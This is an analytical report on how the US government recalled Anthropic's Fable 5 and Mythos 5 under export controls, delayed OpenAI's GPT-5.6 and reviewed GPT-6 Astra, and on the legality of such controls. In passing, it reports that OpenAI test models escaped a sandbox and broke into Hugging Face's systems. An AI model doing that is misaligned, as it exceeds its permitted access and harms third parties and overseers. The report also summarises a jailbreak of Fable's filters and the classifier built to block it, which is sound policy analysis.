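- 5:21 pm: A letter arrives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, putting both models under export controls.
- 8:50 pm: Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access.
- 9:26 pm: Amazon's cloud service announces that it is cutting off both models for all users, at Anthropic's request.
- About 10 pm: Fable's users lose access.

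The 8:50 and 9:26 entries, converted from universal time, come from two outage logs, IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic therefore complied within five hours of the letter and about nine hours after the ultimatum. The 90-minute deadline was set in the phone call and had passed nearly three hours before the letter came, though some accounts attach it to the letter. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension to the day after the directive, probably because it was already 13 June in London.

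Lutnick's letter required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited two provisions of export-control law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

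Transformer argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted the models gone for Americans too. The sequence of events supports that reading, since officials had demanded a complete takedown at 1 pm and turned to the narrower restriction only when Anthropic didn't comply.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. The government first eased its restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list contained more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor reporting cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.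 Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed off the market.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and users regained access to Fable on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. DW reported that Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, tied the withdrawal to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

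### GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to give it only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model.

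In a memo to staff on 25 June, which The Information obtained, Altman wrote that the launch would be a limited preview and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The preview opened to around 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback on them.

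OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limited preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and says such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called it "bad news" that the model was going out in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

That sentence gives the planned release date, which outsiders usually don't know. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but released it on 9 July, so the government's request delayed it by 13 days. OpenAI's own caution may explain a little of the delay, since the company also said it was phasing the release because it was unsure how people might misuse the model. But Altman's post leaves little doubt that he would have released the model to everyone on 26 June if nobody had asked him to wait.

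CAISI tested the model during those 13 days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced late that night that it would launch on Thursday the 9th. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), dated 8 July, also quotes a White House official who said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Altman said on launch day that the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick, Bessent and others, but he didn't say what they were.

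Hardly any of this followed the process in the June executive order. Section 3 of the order gives only a consulting role to the two White House offices that made the request, and it doesn't mention CAISI, which did the testing. The order's 30-day period comes before partners get a model, but OpenAI's wait came after its partners had GPT-5.6.

### The five tests applied

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
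|---|---|---|
| Must the developer ask? | Not at launch; from 12 June yes, for any foreign user | No rule said so, but OpenAI had reason to think it must |
| Does release wait for an answer? | The launch did not; Fable's return did | Yes, for 13 days |
| Can the answer be no? | Yes; officials kept Fable off the market even after clearing Mythos for some users | Yes; officials objected to broad release at first |
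| Does it cover comparable developers? | The letter bound one company | A second company faced restrictions, for a similar stated reason |
| What follows release without approval? | Civil and criminal penalties | No stated penalty, but Anthropic's case was two weeks old |

It is hardest to judge whether OpenAI had to ask the government before releasing its model. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain why the talks began, though it may well explain why OpenAI accepted a delay. Altman told employees that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. That makes sense only if he thought launching without the government's agreement would end up slower, as he had by then seen happen to Anthropic.

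On the six-level ladder, the GPT-5.6 release is clearly level 3 (approval in practice). Anthropic's case is harder to place. Its 9 June launch fits level 1 (voluntary testing), unless officials did explicitly approve it. After 12 June the company faced a binding licence requirement, but Lutnick imposed it by letter on Anthropic alone, and level 4 requires a published rule.

### Recall and delay

Recalling a model after release is compatible with ship-and-see. Even if the government recalled a model every few months through 2027, the answer to this forecast's practical question would still be no if companies kept launching models without waiting for approval. Only the GPT-5.6 case is an example of the practice being forecast, because a finished model was held back until officials agreed to its release.

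The recall still matters to the forecast because it raised what a developer can expect to lose by releasing a model without asking the government first. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had its product, and it lost that product for nearly three weeks while preparing to list its shares. A two-week wait before launch is a small loss by comparison. Officials also have reasons to prefer the wait. A recall disrupts customers and foreign allies, and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Since both sides would rather have the argument before a launch, one recall can lead to several quiet delays.

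If Anthropic did have explicit approval for Fable, one phone call from Amazon undid it. Its competitors would then be more likely to conclude that they need firmer approval, from more senior people, than that approval offers little protection. Lutnick's wish to have every relevant part of government sign off on GPT-5.6 suggests that officials also saw a need for firmer approval.

### Cyber risk, retaliation or improvisation

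Officials said they acted because the models were dangerous. They said Anthropic had put a system with exceptional hacking ability behind filters, a trusted partner had shown that the filters could fail, and the company wouldn't fix them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein. According to IAPP, an unnamed official described the export controls as a "last resort" after hours of pleading. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also believed a group with links to China had obtained access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post identified one suspect user as a South Korean telecommunications company. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

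The technical evidence for an emergency is thin. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. The technique amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", according to Kahn (2026). Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that Amazon's researchers had tried it on flaws that were already public and on code in which they had planted flaws, and that they found nothing new in real software. In one case Fable also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight managed it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

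Defenders of the order can answer that this comparison overlooks their concern about the model behind the filters. A small hole in the filters might lead to a larger one, they can argue, so it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to pause while somebody found out. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Uren, who also criticised the government for having no proper process, thought Anthropic should simply have agreed to look at its safeguards again.

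This defence is fair for a pause of a few days but less convincing for an 18-day ban, especially since CAISI's researchers, according to Anthropic, judged both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, officials either overestimated the danger on 12 June or wanted something besides a technical fix.

Many people suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic went to court. When the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that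 "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The choice of target also looks suspicious. Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated". The denial alone is weak evidence, but some of the administration's conduct supports it. Relations had been improving since April, and officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials stopped trusting the company when it added about 50 more.

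The treatment of OpenAI is better evidence that the government wasn't acting only to hurt Anthropic. Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, and about a week later the White House asked his company to hold back its best model. The feud may still explain why the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution but made only a polite request to OpenAI, though Fable was already on sale, so it was too late to ask for a delay.

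The government's haste is the easiest part to document. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The government reversed itself in two steps within three weeks. Axios' sources said officials were struggling to keep up with the technology and hurriedly reached for "a blunt instrument."

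But officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before that Friday, over the suspected Chinese link, and the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials were already prepared to impose controls when Jassy's remark triggered them, more or less by accident.

These explanations are probably all partly true. Worry about hacking best explains which models the government targeted, and it is the only one of the three that readily applies to OpenAI. Improvisation explains the speed and clumsiness of the June 12 directive. The quarrel with Anthropic perhaps made officials quicker to assume bad faith, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak.

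The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If the administration was retaliating against one developer, it would leave the others alone. If it was improvising, it might relax once it had a written procedure, and OpenAI accepted the delay on the understanding that one was coming. If it was worried about hacking ability, it will want to examine every model above some level of skill, which will soon mean all frontier models as they improve. On the weekend of the recall, one official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later, a source gave GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason for holding it. Officials had described a general policy and then applied it to the next model it covered, which is evidence against retaliation.

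### Whether this was licensing

Critics almost immediately described the interventions as licensing. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios that weekend, predicting that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, which makes the fullest case, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because the punishment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone who came after.

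The White House's reply that nobody needs permission is correct about the general law, since no statute or published rule required OpenAI to wait. But it is hard to accept as a description of what happened to GPT-5.6, given Altman's memo about the government approving customers one by one. Anthropic's case literally involved licensing, because Lutnick wrote in his letter that the company needed a licence.

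Some critics thought the government should have the power to block releases and objected only to how it used that power. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, and the Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". The people arguing over the June interventions were therefore less divided about whether the government should ever stop a release than the word "licensing" suggests.

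The critics are right about GPT-5.6 but go too far when they describe a regime. The two cases prove that officials could get a model off the market within a day, and that a leading developer on good terms with the White House would hold a finished model for two weeks at officials' request. Neither was certain in May. But a regime has to cover developers in general, and these cases are weaker evidence of that than two independent ones would be, because the same officials acted both times, in the same month, over the same kind of capability, and OpenAI made its decision while Anthropic's models were still offline.

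OpenAI also complied, so we can't tell from its case whether the government would have enforced its request against a company that launched anyway. The June reports don't describe a similar request to Google, Meta or xAI. On 9 July, Altman said that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected OpenAI's next model to go through the process too, and guessed that it would be "much smoother".

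## How frontier models have been released since July 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, Sam Altman guessed that the company's next model would go through government testing much more smoothly. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed it beforehand, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released it over their objection. Releases since July are fairly good evidence that companies let officials test their models, but much weaker evidence that they wait for officials' approval.

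### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave two reasons for Astra's delay. In July, the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, therefore required stronger safeguards before release, so OpenAI slowed the model's development.

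A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By this account, the delay was OpenAI's own decision, whereas officials had asked the company to wait before releasing GPT-5.6.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so, and that the new safeguards were good enough for release. A small group of "alpha testers" had full access to the model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 is meant to give roughly the same groups early access to powerful models, though OpenAI presented the programme as its own.

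Altman described the government's review as a "productive process" in an interview just before the launch. He said it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI probably took part both because it finds the testers useful and because it wanted to avoid another delay like the two weeks it lost in June, or losing a product as a competitor had. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote over the summer that the threat of sudden export controls "places significant risk around nonparticipation", even if the review is voluntary on its face.

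OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's leadership decided to launch the model on a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. This fits the White House's position that companies decide when to release their models. But the passage doesn't show that officials lacked a veto, because OpenAI's leaders would have to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient even if officials had one.

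Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, on 3 September, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". GPT-5.6 had also gone to a small group first, and in that case Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers one by one. Outsiders can't easily tell from a staged launch whether officials or the company chose the first customers.

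### How long the reviews took

The clearest measurement is for GPT-5.6, which was released broadly 13 days after its limited preview. For Astra, there is only a rough upper limit of 33 days. The administration finalised its review framework in August, so a review under it can't have started before 1 August, and Astra launched 33 days after that date. Officials may have looked at Astra informally before then, and they may have needed only a few days.

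Companies did not know what to expect from the framework. Officials briefed some of them on it in the first week of August, but Axios listed questions that were still open afterwards, including how long a review would take, who would have access to the models and how a developer should approach the government. The framework also referred to "state of the art" models without defining them.

Limited funding is another reason to doubt that reviews will be reliably quick. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put the operating budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan.

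Even a complete record of delays would miss some of the government's influence, because a review can take place while a company is still doing its own work. Suppose that Corvid, the fictional company used earlier, needs four weeks to finish its safeguards and gives officials the model at the start of that period. The officials finish in three weeks, and Corvid releases the model as soon as its own work is done. An outsider would measure no government delay, yet Corvid might well have waited another month if the officials had still been testing. OpenAI was strengthening Astra's safeguards throughout August, so even if the government's review caused no delay, OpenAI might have held the release until the review ended. It is equally possible that OpenAI allowed the review as a courtesy and would have cut it short if it had dragged on.

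### The release table

The table counts each underlying model as one release, so Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share a row. It omits Fable 5's return on 1 July because the model was not new. It includes GPT-5.6 because the model was broadly released in July, although the government made its request in June.

OpenAI was already comparing Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 3 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on 9 November, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

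"Not researched" in the table means that the research did not cover the point, not that a search found nothing.

| Release | Did the government have it first? | Did broad release wait for assent? | Conditions | Who says so | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | Yes, for at least 13 days | Yes | A limited preview with approved customers | Altman; Axios | What OpenAI changed during the talks |
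| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes, length not stated | Unclear | OpenAI restricted hacking uses; any government conditions unknown | Altman, to Axios | Whether an objection would have stopped the release |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by early September | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Government role not researched |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Not researched | Not researched | Mythos by application only; government role not researched | Anthropic, on access | Government role not researched |
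| Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and the latest Grok | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Government role not researched |

The table lists nine releases. In one, the company waited for the government's agreement. One can't be classified on the available evidence, and the other seven haven't been researched. The table has no confirmed case of a company releasing a model without the government's agreement, but this is weak evidence because only two releases have been examined.

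| Releases counted | Share that waited, if no open case did | Share that waited, if every open case did |
|---|---|---|
| The two with evidence | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| All nine | 1 of 9 (11%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| The eight other than GPT-5.6 | 0 of 8 (0%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

For a majority of the nine releases to have waited, at least four of the eight unresolved cases would also have to be waits. The bottom row is the most relevant to a forecast because the government held back GPT-5.6 before it had any written procedure, but the number of waits in that row could be anywhere from none to all. Showing that approval is already the default, or that it isn't, would require evidence about the other releases.

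There is better evidence on whether officials see models early. They saw both of the examined models before broad release, and Axios reported in September that "leading labs" were taking part in the review, so OpenAI was not the only one. When Anthropic got Fable back in July, it promised the government earlier access to its major new models. Officials therefore probably had the 5.1 and 5.2 versions before the public did, though the promise doesn't confirm that this happened in November.

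### Which models the review would cover

A count of frontier releases can also mislead because the order's early-access scheme applies only to models with enough hacking ability, and the most capable model overall may not be the best hacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post, compares the company's models with some of its competitors':

| Model | ExploitGym | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
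|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 63.1 |

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, while the index combines tests of general ability. Claude Opus 5 beats Astra on the index but scores only about half as high on ExploitGym. If the government's secret threshold fell between the two models, Anthropic could release a model like Opus 5 without review. That release would be evidence against approval being the general default, even if every covered model had to wait for review.

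Fable 5.1 would be a more telling case. It scored almost exactly the same on ExploitGym as GPT-5.6, which officials held back in June because of its "Mythos-like" capability. If they let Fable 5.1 out without asking for a wait, their attitude had softened, or Anthropic had satisfied them in some other way. If they made Anthropic wait, the June policy had survived the arrival of the written framework. (These are OpenAI's figures, and small differences in how testers set up each model could matter.)

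Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the institute had missed one of the company's models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards a few months earlier.

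The U.S. government may have influenced this. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published in *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework not only gives American officials early access but also restricts what a developer may do with an unreleased model. But Altman told Axios the same week that working closely with the institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important, which would be a strange thing to say if OpenAI had just agreed not to work closely with the foreign ones. Anthropic may instead have had its own reasons.

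### Approvals and delays that nobody sees

Cases become public when somebody complains, leaks or gives an interview, so the record undercounts both quick agreements and requests to wait. When the government quickly agrees to a release, the company has little reason to announce it, since customers don't care and critics might call it a licence. A delay may go unnoticed if the company had not announced a release date. If Altman's memo about GPT-5.6 had not leaked and he had not complained in public, the limited preview would have looked like an ordinary cautious launch.

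Both cases examined also come from OpenAI, whose chief executive often talks to reporters. If another developer says nothing, its model may not have been reviewed, or the developer may prefer not to discuss the review. Official statements are of limited help because the White House and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of whether GPT-5.6 had received permission.

A visible delay can be just as hard to interpret. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late. Security worries might lead a company to delay a release on its own, or officials to request the delay. With Astra, the official's statement in August gave at least some evidence about who had made the decision. Without similar evidence, a postponed launch shouldn't be counted as either a company's own decision or a response to a government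 request.

Developers can also change a model before anyone objects. The public version of Astra will review code and fix flaws but refuses to write a demonstration attack. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the public version completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for such an attack, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction for ordinary users than it ultimately wants. It might have chosen the same settings under its own policy, but a company trying to avoid a dispute with the government over hacking would make very similar choices. The review would go smoothly in either case.

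The other large developers made similar choices. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the industry analyst firm Futurum Group, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users. The note treats these as independent decisions, and they may be. But all three companies also saw the government take Fable off the market, which may have influenced them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of independent safety judgements than it seems.

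Companies are trying to agree in advance on what counts as a serious failure. After the June dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is, and OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a rating system. One of Axios' sources thought a common standard might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic. If developers build models to meet a scale that officials accept, officials should openly refuse releases less often. The government could then greatly influence what the public gets even if every launch in the table looks uneventful.

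### Use inside the company

A release review examines a model when its developer is about to release it, but developers use models before then. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models, so no rule about public release would have prevented it.

OpenAI's policy treats internal use as a risk in its own right. An Astra-based model must pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it stays within the limits people set for it, before OpenAI's staff can use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. The company at first restricted the use of Astra models as coding agents and later opened them to more employees. These checks resemble an approval system quite closely, except that the company itself runs them and grants the approval.

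Anthropic says that during testing before launch, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers move software that they couldn't otherwise have moved, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A company that uses a model this way gets much of its value before the public release, including help with building the next model.

Executive Order 14409 barely covers the period when a developer uses a model only internally, because its 30 days of government access depend on a planned release to trusted partners. If Corvid keeps a model for its own researchers and never sells it, those 30 days never begin. A strict approval rule could lengthen this period, since only the developer, and perhaps the government, would have the best model while approval was pending. A rule that covered internal use would have to start earlier, at training or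 at first use by employees, and inspectors would need access to the company's own systems. Neither OpenAI's review in September nor anything reported about GPT-5.6 went that far.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone can download and keep a copy. By contrast, the government got Fable off the market in one evening because Anthropic and Amazon ran it on computers they controlled and could switch it off.

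Publishing weights also removes the distinction between a public version and a restricted one. Anyone with Fable's weights could run the model without its filters, so publishing them would amount to publishing Mythos. Refusals trained into the model itself are a little harder to remove, but people with the weights can remove them by retraining the model.

Officials would have to act on an American open-weight model before its developer published the weights, because they couldn't act afterward. The order's threshold depends on a model's hacking ability, not on how it is distributed, so the developer could still use the voluntary review. It could give the government a month with the model, then let hospitals and banks use it, and then publish the weights. But officials who were unsure about a model would have more reason to say no than they did with Fable, because they couldn't reverse a mistaken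 approval. An approval system that seemed light for companies selling access over the internet could therefore be a heavy burden for open-weight developers.

Chinese developers don't need US government approval to release their models, and Americans can download them. An American approval rule would therefore delay only American models. How much this would weaken the rule depends on how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

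Suppose that Corvid finishes a model on 1 January and officials hold it for 30 days. If the best Chinese open-weight model is six months behind, attackers get a filtered American model at the end of January and an unfiltered Chinese equivalent in July. The review gives defenders an extra month before the American model is released but does not delay the Chinese one. If the lag is only one month, the Chinese model arrives at about the same time as Corvid's, and the review eliminates Corvid's lead. Corvid and both lags are invented. The research behind the release table did not cover the actual lag or any attempt by Washington to restrict Chinese weights.

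The June dispute offers one comparison, because Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was among the models that managed Amazon's task when Anthropic tested them. By Anthropic's account, then, officials already couldn't restrict the ability they cited when they acted against Fable. But the task is a poor measure of how far Chinese models lag in general, because Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 also passed. A task that easy can't distinguish a model three months behind the frontier from one a year behind. Measuring the lag would require running the Chinese models on tests that only the strongest closed models pass, such as the attacks on well-protected browsers that put Astra in OpenAI's critical category.

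## Whether existing law lets the government block a release

No federal law gives officials a general power to stop an AI company from releasing a model to Americans. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order relied on export law, which governs what foreigners may receive. Americans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Developers now have to take the threat of another such order seriously, but it is doubtful that one would survive in court. That doubt raises the odds of a new statute, because an administration has more reason to ask Congress for the power to block releases if its existing powers might fail in the first serious lawsuit than if they are reliable.

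### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain civilian goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through regulations. Most controls work through a list, which exporters check to see whether sending their product to a given country requires a licence. Exporting without a required licence can bring heavy fines, and an individual who breaks the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

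Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a Canadian colleague there who isn't a U.S. permanent resident, their company has exported the blueprints to Canada.

BIS can also control something new without changing its list, by privately telling a company in an "is informed" letter that particular exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often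 as a first step toward a public rule. HSF Kramer noted that Nvidia got one in 2025.

The export regulations don't cover technology or software already published, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on freely. This exclusion protects ordinary scientific and open-source publishing, but it also makes export law poorly suited to restricting a model whose weights anyone can download.

### The two authorities in Lutnick's letter

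In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick demanded an "individually-validated license" for any foreign access, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited.

One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows "is informed" letters where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but gave no facts to support it. His order also went far beyond the listed countries. It covered Canadians and cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which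 was testing the models at the time. The government's best reply is that a worldwide rule prevents evasion, since a Chinese agency can open an account in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreigner.

The other is section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress wrote it for technologies that several agencies have identified together, after public comment. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had for skipping it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS later replied that the law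 required no review by other agencies. That is a reasonable defence of a letter that rests on section 744.22(b) alone, but it does little to support the claim that Anthropic's models were an "emerging technology" in the statute's sense.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both authorities apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Its models run on servers, commonly inside the United States, and the weights stay there when a user sends a prompt and gets an answer. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Rozenshtein, who called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, distinguished three things Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the model.

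The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. If Corvid lets a foreign employee copy the weights of a controlled model, it has released them to that employee. But a control on weights doesn't apply to customers, because they never receive the weights.

A control on a model's answers would apply to some customers. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. But this argument would cover only those answers, and Lutnick's letter didn't name any controlled item that Fable's answers would help someone build. To justify banning the whole model, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

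The letter targeted the models themselves, so it seems to depend on the broadest theory, that using a model remotely is an export. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use, and the bill would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

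The government's strongest answer is that access to a model may release its technology to foreigners through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can do this with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. BIS also wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

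The government would probably lose if it relied on the access theory alone. Courts are reluctant to defer to a new reading of an old regulation when it takes people by surprise. The access theory did, as the Cato Institute (2026) pointed out, although a few legal scholars had foreseen it. BIS is allowed to change its position, and it could say that it wrote its old opinions for ordinary business software.

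The table applies the older reading and the June letter to Corvid, assuming that it hosts a model in Ohio.

| What happens | BIS's earlier position | Under a letter like Lutnick's |
|---|---|---|
| An American in Ohio uses the model | No export | No licence needed |
| A Canadian on a work visa in Ohio uses it | Probably no export | Licence needed |
| A user in Toronto uses it | No export, if only answers cross the border | Licence needed |
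| A Canadian employee in Ohio copies the weights | An export if the weights are controlled | Licence needed |
| Corvid publishes the weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations once published | Not addressed |

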